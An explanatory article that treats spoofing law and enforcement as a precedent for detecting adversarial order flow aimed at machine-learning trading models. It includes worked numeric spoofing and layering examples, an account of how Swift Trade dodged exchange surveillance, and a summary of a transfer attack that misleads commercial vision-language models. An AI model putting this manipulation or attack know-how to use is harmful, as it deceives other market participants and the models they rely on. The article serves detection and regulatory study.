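# Spoofing surveillance as a precedent for detecting order flow aimed at AI trading models

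## Order books, spoofing and adversarial inputs

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places buy or sell orders intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them. While the orders stand, other traders see more supply or demand than exists, and some trade at prices they would otherwise have refused. US law has banned spoofing by name in futures markets since 2010, and exchanges and regulators run systems that search trading records for it.

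Many of the traders whom spoofers deceive are programs that trade on what an exchange displays. Such programs can err when someone tampers with the display. Machine-learning researchers have spent more than a decade studying similar failures, mostly in image classifiers, and call the doctored inputs adversarial examples. As trading firms use machine-learning models for more of their forecasting, spoofing and this research have come to overlap, and the record of spoofing enforcement is an obvious place to look for guidance on protecting those models.

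### The order book

More than half of the world's markets use a limit order book, according to the survey *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). This book is an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, arranged by price. An order to buy is a bid and an order to sell is an offer, and each states a price and a quantity. The highest bid and the lowest offer are the best prices, and the mid price is halfway between them. Prices move in steps of a fixed minimum size, called the tick.

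Suppose the best bid for a share is $100.00 and the best offer is $100.01. A new order to buy at $100.00 waits in the book because no one is offering to sell at that price. A new order to buy at $100.05 trades immediately at $100.01, the price of the sell order already in the book. If the buyer wants more shares than that offer contains, the exchange works up through the higher-priced offers until it has filled the order or reached the buyer's limit.

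Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. A buyer can therefore pay the offer now, or bid a cent less and wait, at the risk that nobody sells to them. A buyer who spoofs tries to get the lower price without the wait by deceiving other traders into selling.

Traders can cancel an order at any time before it trades, and they constantly do so for honest reasons. Gould and colleagues note that many traders submit orders and cancel them immediately, often because a program is looking for volume that the exchange does not display. Traders can also have honest reasons to place orders larger than they want filled. Some futures markets divide each trade among the orders waiting at the best price in proportion to their size, so a trader who wants a modest quantity gains by asking for more. An oversized order or a quick cancellation is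 therefore not proof of spoofing.

### What the public feed shows and hides

Nasdaq sells traders a data feed, TotalView-ITCH, that covers the full depth of displayed orders in each stock. The feed sends a message when an order is added and further messages when it is traded, changed or cancelled. Subscribers can use these messages to rebuild the whole displayed book as it changes.

People who read the public order feed mostly cannot see who is behind an order. Nasdaq has a message format for orders that carry no firm's name, which identifies each order only by a reference number valid for one day. If one person places a bid and, a moment later, a much larger offer, the feed shows two orders with nothing to link them. Even institutions with better access have trouble identifying the trader. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) points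 out that a clearing house mainly sees which broker a trade came through, and that a spoofer can spread orders over several brokers and exchanges.

The displayed order book is also incomplete. Many exchanges accept "iceberg" orders, which show only part of their size, and some accept orders that are fully hidden. Many traders also don't reveal their plans until they trade. The book shows only what traders have chosen to announce, so anyone who treats it as the whole of supply and demand is making an assumption.

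### Why programs read the book

Programs make that assumption because the book does help to predict prices, at least over very short horizons. The usual summary is the order-book imbalance. Write B for the displayed volume of bids and A for the displayed volume of offers, both at the best prices. Then

imbalance = (B − A) / (B + A)

The result lies between −1 and +1. It is zero when the two sides match, positive when buyers dominate and negative when sellers do. It helps predict price moves because the best bid falls once every share in its queue has traded or been cancelled, and a short queue tends to run out before a long one. If 500 shares of bids face 5,000 shares of offers, the bids will probably run out first, and the mid price will drop.

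How strong is the effect? Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, measured it on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014. For each stock they took 25,200 moments between one change of the mid price and the next, recorded the imbalance, and fitted a curve giving the probability that the next change would be upward:

P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × imbalance)))

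The coefficient b was positive for all ten stocks. It was large for the five priced under $50, where a one-cent tick is a large step relative to the price, and small for the five priced above $100. When the imbalance was close to +1, the fitted probability of a price rise was about 0.8 to 0.9 in the cheaper group and 0.6 to 0.7 in the more expensive group. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk*, a 2016 paper, reports that traders act on the imbalance, starting to anticipate the next price move when it is strong and staying inactive when it is weak.

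Anyone with a trading account and enough money or credit to back their orders can add to the displayed volume, and so can influence a forecast that relies on it.

### One spoof in numbers

A trader wants to buy 500 shares and would rather not pay the offer price, so they bid for 500 at $100.00. This is the genuine order, the one the trader wants filled. Assume it is the only bid at that price and other people are offering 500 shares at $100.01. The imbalance is (500 − 500) / 1,000, or 0, and nobody has a reason to hurry.

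The trader now adds offers for 4,500 shares at $100.01, with no wish to sell any of them. The display shows 500 shares bid and 5,000 offered:

(500 − 5,000) / (500 + 5,000) = −4,500 / 5,500 ≈ −0.82

A trading program holds 500 shares and sells whenever the imbalance drops below −0.6. It sells them at $100.00 to the trader, who has the best bid. The trader then cancels the 4,500 false shares. All this can happen in a fraction of a second, and the trader saves one cent a share compared with buying at the offer, or $5 in total. Gains this small are worthwhile only if the trader repeats the scheme many times, which is easy to automate.

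The program's rule had some empirical basis. In the curve that Gould and Bonart fitted for Microsoft, the chance that the next move is upward is about 12% at an imbalance of −0.82, compared with roughly even odds when the book is balanced. A program built on that curve has good reason to sell at this imbalance, provided the volume is real. For Google, one of the higher-priced stocks, the same imbalance lowers the chance only to about 40%.

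The false orders also put the trader at risk. In this example, any false quantity above 1,500 shares would have pushed the imbalance past −0.6, and every share beyond that adds exposure. If a large buyer takes all 5,000 shares on offer, the trader will have sold 4,500 shares they never meant to sell. Buying them back one cent higher costs $45, nine times the gain the trader wanted.

### Layering

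Spoofers reduce the risk of a fill by keeping their false orders away from the best price. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, observe that spoofers rarely post at the best price, where any program waiting to make a big purchase could fill the order. They place orders deeper in the book, at a distance that still moves the market but makes a fill unlikely. Placing several false orders at successive prices on one side of the book is called layering.

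Layering cannot deceive a program that looks only at the best prices, because nothing changes there. It works on programs that read several price levels, and those use a wider version of the same formula. Number the levels outward from the best price, and let w be the weight that the program gives to each level:

imbalance = Σ w(B − A) / Σ w(B + A)

Suppose the earlier book holds 500 shares at each of four prices on both sides, and the trader's genuine bid is at the best bid price. The trader places no orders at the best offer price but layers sell orders at the three prices behind it.

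| Price | Real shares offered | False shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $100.01 | 500 | 0 |
| $100.02 | 500 | 3,000 |
| $100.03 | 500 | 3,000 |
| $100.04 | 500 | 3,000 |

With equal weights, the four-level imbalance falls from 0 to (2,000 − 11,000) / 13,000, or about −0.69. This triggers a program with the same −0.6 threshold, which sells to the trader at $100.00 as before. The trader needed 9,000 false shares instead of 4,500, but someone must now buy 500 real shares at $100.01, and 500 more that were already waiting at $100.02, before reaching any of the false ones.

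Fabre and Challet cite estimates in which the weights on orders do not shrink steadily with distance from the best price, so an order well behind that price may move the market more than a nearer one. If that holds generally, placing a false order where it is least likely to be filled does not always make it the least effective.

Tao and colleagues reduce the spoofer's decision to a small model. A buyer wants two shares, and buying them immediately costs 10 + 11 = 21. Waiting one period costs 19 if the book has moved down by one unit and 23 if it has moved up, so with probability p of a rise the expected cost is 19 + 4p. Now the buyer posts a false offer for one share, one unit behind the best offer. Sellers appear stronger and the probability of a rise drops to some lower value, p′. There is also a probability q that someone buys the false share, in which case replacing it costs one unit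 more than it fetched. The expected cost becomes

19 + 4p′ + q

Spoofing beats honest waiting whenever q is smaller than 4(p − p′). If the false order cuts the chance of a rise from 0.5 to 0.3, spoofing pays as long as the chance of an unwanted fill is below 0.8, a condition that is easy to meet. The model is deliberately crude, with a single spoofer and traders who never learn, but it isolates the two factors that matter, which are how far the other traders react and how likely the false order is to trade.

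### Adversarial examples

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem in what has become its standard form:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the alteration δ, within the permitted set S, that makes the loss as large as possible. For images, S usually limits how much each pixel can change, so that a person won't notice the alteration.

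The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, recognised correctly. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's loss, then moved the value in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet classified the altered version as a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

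They use simple arithmetic to explain why such a small change was enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, the total moves by ε × m × n. Each input changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs, and an image has a great many.

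Newer models are still vulnerable. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered images to make models describe a different scene chosen by the attackers, and succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial systems. They used a transfer attack, computing the alterations on freely available models and then using them against the commercial ones, whose inner workings they had no access to. On six of the ten systems, halving the permitted change to each pixel cut the average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably prevent the attack, and on GPT-5.5 it raised the success rate from 64% to 70%.

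### From false orders to adversarial order flow

The worked spoof fits the formula fairly well. The input x is the displayed book, the alteration δ is the 4,500 false shares, and the model's wrong output is its decision to sell. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) call spoofing orders "naive hand-crafted adversarial perturbations" in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*. In their version of the formula, S limits the money an attacker would need to back the orders, whereas the image researchers limit the change to a pixel. Goldblum and colleagues also stress how directly the attacker reaches the victim. The exchange sends everyone the same data, so an order placed in the book soon reaches every model that reads it.

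Spoofing, however, is defined by the trader's intent to cancel, while an adversarial example is defined by its effect on a model. A spoof can deceive a human trader with no model involved, and someone could mislead a model with orders they are willing to have filled. Here, "adversarial order flow" means orders placed to make a trading model predict or act wrongly, whether or not the trader cancels them.

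Some of the experience gained in catching spoofing should help in catching adversarial order flow. Both leave traces in the same order records, and anyone who misleads a trading model for money must profit from its mistake through a trade somewhere, so investigators can look for that trade as well as the suspicious orders. It is unclear, though, how much of that experience depends on features of hand-made spoofs, such as lopsided size and quick cancellations. Goldblum and colleagues warn that orders chosen by mathematical optimisation may be harder to detect than hand-made ones. And if the attacker uses small orders and lets them trade, there may be no intent to cancel for anyone to prove.

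## From general manipulation law to a ban on spoofing, 1934 to 2014

Until 2010, no American statute banned spoofing by name, so regulators had to treat false orders as manipulation or fraud. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers shares. The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 covers futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Both forbid manipulation, but Congress wrote them long before anyone could post and cancel an order within a second.

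### What regulators had to prove before 2010

*The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*, by the law firm Milbank, lists four things the government had to prove in a futures manipulation case: the accused was able to influence market prices, the accused specifically intended to do so, an artificial price existed, and the accused caused it. An artificial price does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Specific intent means that the accused was aiming at the forbidden result, so carelessness was not enough. A charge of attempted manipulation required specific intent but not an artificial price.

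The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, seldom proved manipulation. In *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*, the lawyers Kluchenek and Kahn (2013) count only one manipulation case that the CFTC had litigated to a final win in almost 40 years. Commissioner Bart Chilton complained in 2009 that proving manipulation was "so onerous as to be almost impossible".

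The CFTC's one win was against Anthony DiPlacido, a floor broker who traded electricity futures. He had bid above the lowest available offer and offered below the highest available bid, so the agency could argue that he paid more than he had to and that the resulting prices were artificial.

A spoofer leaves no such evidence. Suppose the trader in the earlier example wants 500 futures contracts instead of shares. The program sells at $100.00, which was the best bid both before the false offers appeared and while they stood, so no trade happens at an unusual price. To call $100.00 artificial, the CFTC would have to show that the program would otherwise have waited for another cent, and the false offers that misled it would already be gone from the order book.

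Under the older law, showing that a trader intended to move a price might not be enough to prove manipulation. In a case decided in 2018, the CFTC accused Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, of manipulating an interest-rate contract with their bids. The judge found no evidence that the bids were at artificial prices. He rejected an argument that would "conflate artificial prices with the mere intent to affect prices", according to the law firm Skadden's *Federal District Court Dismisses CFTC Price Manipulation Claims and Resets the Standard* (2018). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2018) reports that he also found no credible evidence that DRW had ever made a bid it thought nobody could accept.

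The CFTC also tried other parts of the Commodity Exchange Act. In 2011 and 2013 it settled with two firms, Bunge and Gelber, over orders they had placed before the market opened, when traders can enter and cancel orders but nothing trades. During this period the exchange publishes a running estimate of the opening price. The firms entered large orders, watched how far the estimate moved, and cancelled. If an order to buy 100 contracts moved the estimate less at $1.00 than at $1.05, more volume was waiting at $1.00, and the firms could use that information once trading began.

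The CFTC charged both firms with causing false prices to be reported and with making false reports that affect a commodity's price. Kluchenek and Kahn argue that neither charge clearly fitted. The first requires a transaction, but an unfilled order is arguably not one. The second requires an effect on the commodity's price, but the estimate stops reflecting an order as soon as the trader cancels it.

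The law on shares fitted spoofing better. Section 9(a)(2) of the 1934 Act forbids a series of transactions that moves a share's price, or makes trading look active, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) forbids manipulative and deceptive devices that break the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets. Both sections centre on deceiving other traders, and neither requires an artificial price. But section 9(a)(2) refers to transactions, and a spoofer hopes the false orders are never executed. Kluchenek and Kahn note that a spoofing case in shares requires some of the trader's orders to be executed. In practice these are the genuine orders that the spoofer uses to profit from the false ones.

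### What Congress banned in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation, became law on 21 July 2010. Its section 747 amended the Commodity Exchange Act to ban three "disruptive practices". The third, in section 4c(a)(5)(C), is spoofing, which Congress defined as "bidding or offering" with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The ban took effect in July 2011.

The spoofing ban applies to any person trading on a "registered entity", which includes futures exchanges and swap trading platforms but not stock exchanges.

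"Bidding or offering" means that placing an order is enough, and nobody has to trade. The words "with the intent to cancel" separate a spoof from any other order by the trader's intent when placing it. A trader who places an order in good faith but changes their mind and cancels half a second later has not spoofed, while one who meant to cancel from the start has, even if a fast buyer fills the order first.

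The definition does not require an artificial price, a profit, a victim or a genuine order on the other side of the book. If the example took place in a futures market, the trader would have broken the law by posting the 4,500 false offers, whether or not the program reacted. This removes most of what made the older cases hard, but proving the trader's intent is still difficult.

The ban covers spoofing as Congress defined it, as well as conduct that is "of the character of" spoofing or that traders commonly know by that name. Kluchenek and Kahn observe that this wording leaves the CFTC to decide what else the ban covers.

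Orders that a trader is willing to have filled, as DRW's bids apparently were, still fall outside the core definition of spoofing. Adversarial order flow made of such orders would be spoofing only if a court stretched the statute's phrase "of the character of" to cover it.

### The CFTC's guidance of 2013

The CFTC published a draft interpretation in March 2011, received 16 comments and issued its final guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), in May 2013. Under the guidance, spoofing requires "some degree of intent, or scienter [a guilty state of mind], beyond recklessness", so someone who floods a market with careless orders is not spoofing.

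Some trade groups asked the CFTC to require manipulative intent, and the Commodity Markets Council asked it to limit the definition of spoofing to orders that a trader enters to mislead others and exploit the deception. The CFTC refused to add manipulative intent, saying that this would contradict the statute.

The energy company BG suggested exempting any order that other traders had a chance to fill, however briefly. That would have made the ban largely ineffective, because other traders could have filled every false order in the earlier examples.

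The guidance gives four examples of spoofing:

- submitting or cancelling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system;
- doing so to delay someone else's trades;
- submitting or cancelling several orders to create a false appearance of market depth;
- submitting or cancelling orders with the intent to create artificial price movements.

The first two examples have little to do with misleading anyone about supply and demand, and rely on the statutory phrase "of the character of". The third is what traders call layering. The fourth, which was not in the draft, reintroduces artificial prices, but only as something the trader intends to create, so the CFTC does not have to show that one existed.

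The CFTC's guidance allows traders to cancel part of an order in good faith. The Futures Industry Association had pointed out that traders sometimes enter a larger order than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the remainder once they have enough. But a partial fill does not excuse a trader who meant to cancel the whole order and had part of it filled by a fast counterparty first. To distinguish the two cases, the CFTC looks at market conditions and the person's pattern of trading, including how often their orders are filled. It does not require a pattern, so a single order can be enough if the trader intended to cancel it before it was filled.

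### The objection that most orders are cancelled

Critics of the ban argue that its definition of spoofing is too vague because it describes what most traders do all day. Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, estimated that high-frequency traders cancel at least 90% of their orders. At that rate, a firm that sends 1,000 orders expects from the start to cancel at least 900, which raises the question of whether it intends to cancel them. Kluchenek and Kahn answer that knowledge is not the same as intent, though knowledge on this scale "could come close".

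The law firm Thompson Coburn proposed a narrower reading in *Was that trader really 'spoofing'* (2016). It takes Congress's phrase "the intent to cancel" to mean an unqualified intent. An ordinary high-frequency trader's intent is conditional, because the trader keeps the order if the price holds and cancels it if the price moves. The difference can also be described by whether the trader wants the order filled. A market maker (a firm that makes money by standing ready to buy and sell) usually does, whereas the spoofer in the earlier example would have been stuck with 4,500 unwanted sales and a $45 loss if its orders had been filled.

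This answer works well for clear cases, but Kluchenek and Kahn raise a harder one, in which a program cancels all its remaining orders after a certain number of fills. Suppose a trader needs 100 contracts, bids for 100 at each of five prices, and cancels the rest as soon as one bid is filled. At least 400 of the 500 contracts are certain to be cancelled. On Thompson Coburn's reading, the trader is probably innocent, since a fill on any one of the bids would be welcome. Yet the book shows five times the trader's real demand, and a program that reads five levels of it will be as misled as if someone had spoofed it. Whether the orders are illegal depends on the trader's purpose, which is only loosely related to the accuracy of the book.

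The phrase "of the character of" is more open to a vagueness challenge than the definition of spoofing, because it has no stated limit. The courts have largely settled whether the definition itself is too vague. Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the ban, argued that it was, and a federal appeals court rejected his argument in 2017.

### What CME Rule 575 adds

CME Group runs several of the largest US futures exchanges and can discipline the people who trade on them. In September 2014 it adopted Rule 575, which defined prohibited disruptive trading practices more precisely than its earlier rules had. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2014), the notice that introduced the rule, states that the exchanges had already been punishing such practices under much broader rules, including one against "dishonorable or uncommercial conduct".

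CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) contains the version in force since August 2026. Part A follows the statute but specifies the timing by forbidding anyone to enter an order with the intent, "at the time of order entry", to cancel it before execution. It also covers traders who plan to modify an order so that it won't trade. Part B forbids orders and other messages entered with intent to mislead other market participants. Part C deals with overloading or delaying computer systems. Part D covers anyone who disrupts orderly trading on purpose or with reckless disregard for the effect, so CME can punish some reckless conduct that the federal spoofing ban does not reach.

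The notice is also more practical than the CFTC's guidance. To judge an order, CME's investigators may consider how large it was compared with the market and with the trader's own position, how long it stood, where it was in the queue, whether the best price changed when it arrived, and what the trader was doing in related markets. An order can break the rule no matter how long it stood. CME can find intent without a confession if the conduct was "more likely than not" meant to have a forbidden effect.

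Several common practices are allowed. A trader may show 100 contracts on one side of the book and 10 on the other. They may place orders at several prices to get an early place in each queue, and cancel some as the market changes. Where the exchange divides trades in proportion to order size, they may ask for more than they expect to get, as long as they could pay for a full fill. Iceberg orders are also lawful, but not as part of a scheme. CME gives the example of a trader who places an iceberg bid and then layers larger offers above it, so that the falling price fills the bid.

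One of CME's examples closely resembles adversarial order flow. A trader places orders in one market to learn how someone else's algorithm responds in a related market. The trader then places an order in the related market for the algorithm to trade against, and enters more orders in the first market to trigger the algorithm. CME treats this as a breach of part A, because the trader did not want the orders in the first market executed, and of part B, because the trader meant them to mislead.

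If the trader had been content to see those orders filled, Part A would no longer apply. Part B might, since it does not depend on cancellation, and CME says it will generally find intent to mislead where the purpose was to induce another participant to act. But the notice does not settle the point, because CME also describes the offence as creating a false impression of market depth or interest, and a trader who will honour an order can reply that the interest was real.

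### Shares, where spoofing has no statute of its own

Section 747 left the stock markets under the older law, which had proved workable. In September 2010, two months after Dodd-Frank, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers, fined Trillium Brokerage Services $1 million for layering between November 2006 and January 2007. It also punished 11 individuals.

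FINRA (2010) counted more than 46,000 instances by nine of the firm's traders. Their profits came to about $575,000, or roughly $12.50 each time.

FINRA relied on general rules in the settlement, which Feldman summarises in *Trillium Brokerage Services, LLC*. One of these rules bars members from publishing a quotation unless they believe it represents a genuine bid or offer. This comes close to a ban on spoofing and does not require proof of any effect on the price. The settlement also describes the layering as a way to take advantage of other firms' algorithmic trading, so even this early case involved orders aimed at programs. However, Trillium neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested FINRA's reasoning.

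The British case against Swift Trade, a Canadian firm, went through the courts. In May 2011 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, decided to fine the firm £8 million for layering on the London Stock Exchange throughout 2007. British law at the time defined market abuse mainly by its effect. The definition covered orders that "give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading impression" of supply, demand or price, with an exception for orders placed for legitimate reasons and in line with accepted market practice. An intention to cancel was strong evidence of abuse, but the definition did not require it.

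The FSA's *Decision Notice* (2011) reconstructs one minute of trading in a single share:

| Time | What Swift Trade did |
|---|---|
| 08:20:49 | Began entering three large bids, for 60,000 shares in total |
| 08:21:01 | Sold 6,000 shares at 826p |
| 08:21:06 | Began cancelling the bids |
| 08:21:13 | Began entering four large offers, for 80,000 shares in total |
| 08:21:23 | Bought 6,000 shares at 823p |
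| 08:21:27 | Began cancelling the offers |

The gain was 3p on 6,000 shares, or £180. That day the firm placed 491 orders for 20,000 shares each in this stock, and only three traded even in part. It deleted the orders after 18 seconds on average, a long time by the standards of trading programs. The FSA put the firm's total profit at more than £1.75 million.

Swift Trade also adapted when others tried to stop it. The exchange had a tool that searched for large orders on one side of the book, followed by a trade on the other side and then the deletion of the large orders. In May 2007 the tool produced 3,991 alerts for the broker Swift Trade used to reach the market. In June the broker limited how many orders each trader could have open and how quickly they could add more, and alerts fell to 78. Swift Trade's traders switched to fewer, larger orders, which were harder to spot, and the firm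 signed up with a second broker without mentioning the exchange's concerns. In November the tool produced 15,737 alerts for the second broker, whose only client was Swift Trade.

Swift Trade argued that it had traded only contracts with its brokers that tracked share prices, not the shares themselves, and that the brokers had placed the matching orders on the exchange. According to the FSA, a tribunal dismissed this argument in January 2013 as contrary to common sense. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine later that year. Experts for Swift Trade had also argued that short-lived orders away from the best price could not have moved the market. The FSA replied that such orders do influence the price, because traders look at the depth of the order book when they decide whether to buy or sell.

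Swift Trade's side also suggested that if the layering harmed anyone, it harmed only algorithmic traders, and that more traditional investors may even have saved money. The FSA rejected this argument as "very flawed". It found that layering damages everyone's confidence in prices, and that a strategy designed to exploit algorithmic trading is still abuse because algorithmic trading is a legitimate activity.

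## The first cases in which trading programs were deceived, 2007 to 2017

In late 2007, while Swift Trade was still layering orders in London, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, began making money from a trading program in Oslo. They did not know each other, but each had worked out how the program set its prices. They bought and sold real shares and placed no false orders, and the courts had to decide whether such trading could be manipulation.

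### The program that moved its prices after every trade

The program belonged to Timber Hill, a market maker owned by the American firm Interactive Brokers. In a few thinly traded Norwegian shares, it usually kept both a bid and a higher offer in the book all day and earned the difference. After every trade it moved both prices, up if someone had bought and down if someone had sold. The flaw was that even a very small trade moved them. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that this was "fairly obvious", according to Information Age, a British technology magazine. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," he said.

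According to Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, the traders worked in three phases. They bought a fairly large block of shares from the program. They then bought small amounts at each new offer price, without taking everything on offer, and the program raised its prices each time. Finally they sold all the shares back to it. An invented example shows the arithmetic, assuming that the program moves its prices by one krone per trade:

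| Trade | Program's bid and offer afterwards |
|---|---|
| (before the first trade) | 99 and 101 |
| Buy 1,000 shares at 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Buy 10 at 102 | 101 and 103 |
| Buy 10 at 103 | 102 and 104 |
| Buy 10 at 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Buy 10 at 105 | 104 and 106 |
| Sell 520 at 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Sell 520 at 103 | 102 and 104 |

The trader pays 105,140 kroner and receives 107,640, a profit of 2,500. Selling the first 1,000 shares back immediately at 100 would have lost 1,000 kroner. The 40 extra shares turn that loss into a profit because they raise the program's bid by four kroner at very little cost.

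Larsen and Veiby also ran the scheme in reverse, selling first and buying back lower. They usually had to finish within a few minutes, before another trader broke the pattern, and sometimes they lost money. Prosecutors charged one with 42 instances and the other with 30. Before commission, the first gained 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442 kroner, or between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance.

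The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms. *Robotsaken*, a presentation on the investigation (Kjøde, 2010), reports that three exchange members accounted for 80 to 90% of the trading in most of the suspicious episodes. On 14 March 2008 the price of one of the shares, Odfjell, swung so much that the exchange halted trading in it.

### Why the Norwegian judges acquitted

In October 2010 a court in Oslo gave the two men suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated most of their gains. They appealed, arguing that predicting an algorithm's reactions is not manipulation, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. An appeal court agreed and acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012. By then Norwegian traders regarded them as Robin Hood figures, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day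 Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

The judgment was less favourable to Larsen and Veiby than this reception suggests. All five judges found that their trades had given misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and had secured prices at an artificial level. Norwegian law, like the British law applied to Swift Trade, defined manipulation mainly by such effects. Judge Webster wrote that ordinary speculators try to profit from price swings, but these two bought their small lots to create one. It did not matter that the trades were real and could lose money, or that the prices soon fell back. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2011 that an artificial price need not last. In that case, a trader held a share at €73 for one second and bought 4,350 of them before the price settled at €80.15.

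Three of the five judges nevertheless acquitted, relying on an unwritten principle of Norwegian law that exempts conduct that fits the wording of an offence but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Webster noted that expert witnesses had testified that the market accepted such trading, and that the two men were small traders who had acted openly and given no false information. They had also removed an inefficiency, she reasoned, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. And because a firm may decide that losing a little to clever counterparties is cheaper than perfecting its program, she was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to such a program. She acquitted "under tvil", or with doubt.

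It is unclear how far Webster thought the trades misled other people. When she applied the wording of the law, she said that only a trained eye would see through the pattern, since the market could see which broker the orders came through but not that one person was behind them. When she weighed the harm, she accepted the experts' opinion that other traders were not misled, because the shares left unsold at the lower price showed that demand had not really risen.

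Judge Tønder, for the two dissenters, saw no legitimate purpose in the trades. The men could have reported the weakness to the regulator if they had wanted to expose it, but they exploited it for months instead. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader. A person who priced shares this way would soon notice the losses and stop, but a program repeats its mistake, and everyone else sees wrong prices, until someone responsible for the program notices.

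A month after the judgment, the prosecutor asked in *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012) whether people were now free to manipulate the market whenever the counterparty was a robot. The majority had not gone that far, since it relied heavily on the small sums and the limited harm. But the case shows that adversarial order flow can exist without spoofing. Larsen and Veiby found a program's rule by testing it, then made trades chosen to make it misprice shares. They never needed to cancel an order, so the American definition of spoofing would not have covered them.

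### Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, wanted his large orders to influence other trading programs but almost never trade. He commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other algorithms to react.

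The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of trades in copper futures, where a tick is 5 in the exchange's units. Coscia offered a few contracts at 32,755, above the market. His program then placed large bids at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, so that demand seemed to be rising towards his offer, and someone bought from him at 32,755. Next he bid for five contracts at 32,750, and the program offered 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765. Someone sold to him at 32,750, and the program cancelled the large offers. He made one tick on five contracts in about two-thirds of a second.

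Coscia repeated this tens of thousands of times. He placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order. Some of the large orders would have committed him to as much as $50 million if filled, but the program cancelled them when a timer ran out (usually after some milliseconds), when someone filled part of a large order, or when someone filled the small order completely.

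The prosecution compared how often his two kinds of order traded:

| Exchange | Small orders that traded | Large orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange said that most traders use roughly one order size and have one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only person his team had looked at in that period whose small and large orders had completely different rates.

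An expert witness also calculated an order-to-trade ratio, dividing the average size of the orders a trader showed by the average size of the trades that resulted. Coscia's ratio was 1,592%, meaning his average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade. Other traders' ratios ranged from 91% to 264%. The measure is useful because a high cancellation rate alone does not raise it. A market maker who places only ten-contract orders and cancels 98% of them will have a ratio near 100% if the rest trade in full. Coscia's ratio was high because he cancelled his large orders and let his small ones trade.

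Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders lasted more than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders.

Three algorithmic trading firms described their losses. Citadel's witness put the firm's loss at $480 in 400 milliseconds, and a witness from Teza Technologies said he had lost $10,000 in an hour. Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets thought his firm had "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Witnesses also told the jury that the large orders had tricked their algorithms, and that Coscia's trading had led some traders to leave the market.

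Coscia replied that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded with them. He said he had noticed over the years that more trading happened when one side of the book was larger than the other, and had built a program around that. His account describes the effect of order-book imbalance and fairly explains why the scheme worked. When investigators asked why only the large orders had safeguards against being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him on every count of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

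### What the Seventh Circuit decided

On appeal, Coscia argued that the spoofing ban was too vague to enforce because neither the CFTC nor the industry had defined the term when he was trading, and because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court rejected this argument in August 2017, holding that Congress had defined spoofing in the statute and that this gave him enough notice. It also held that his conduct was so plainly spoofing that he could not rely on doubts a trader might have about less clear cases. The court added that the intent requirement limits prosecutors, because they can charge only people who they believe a jury will find intended to cancel their orders when they placed them.

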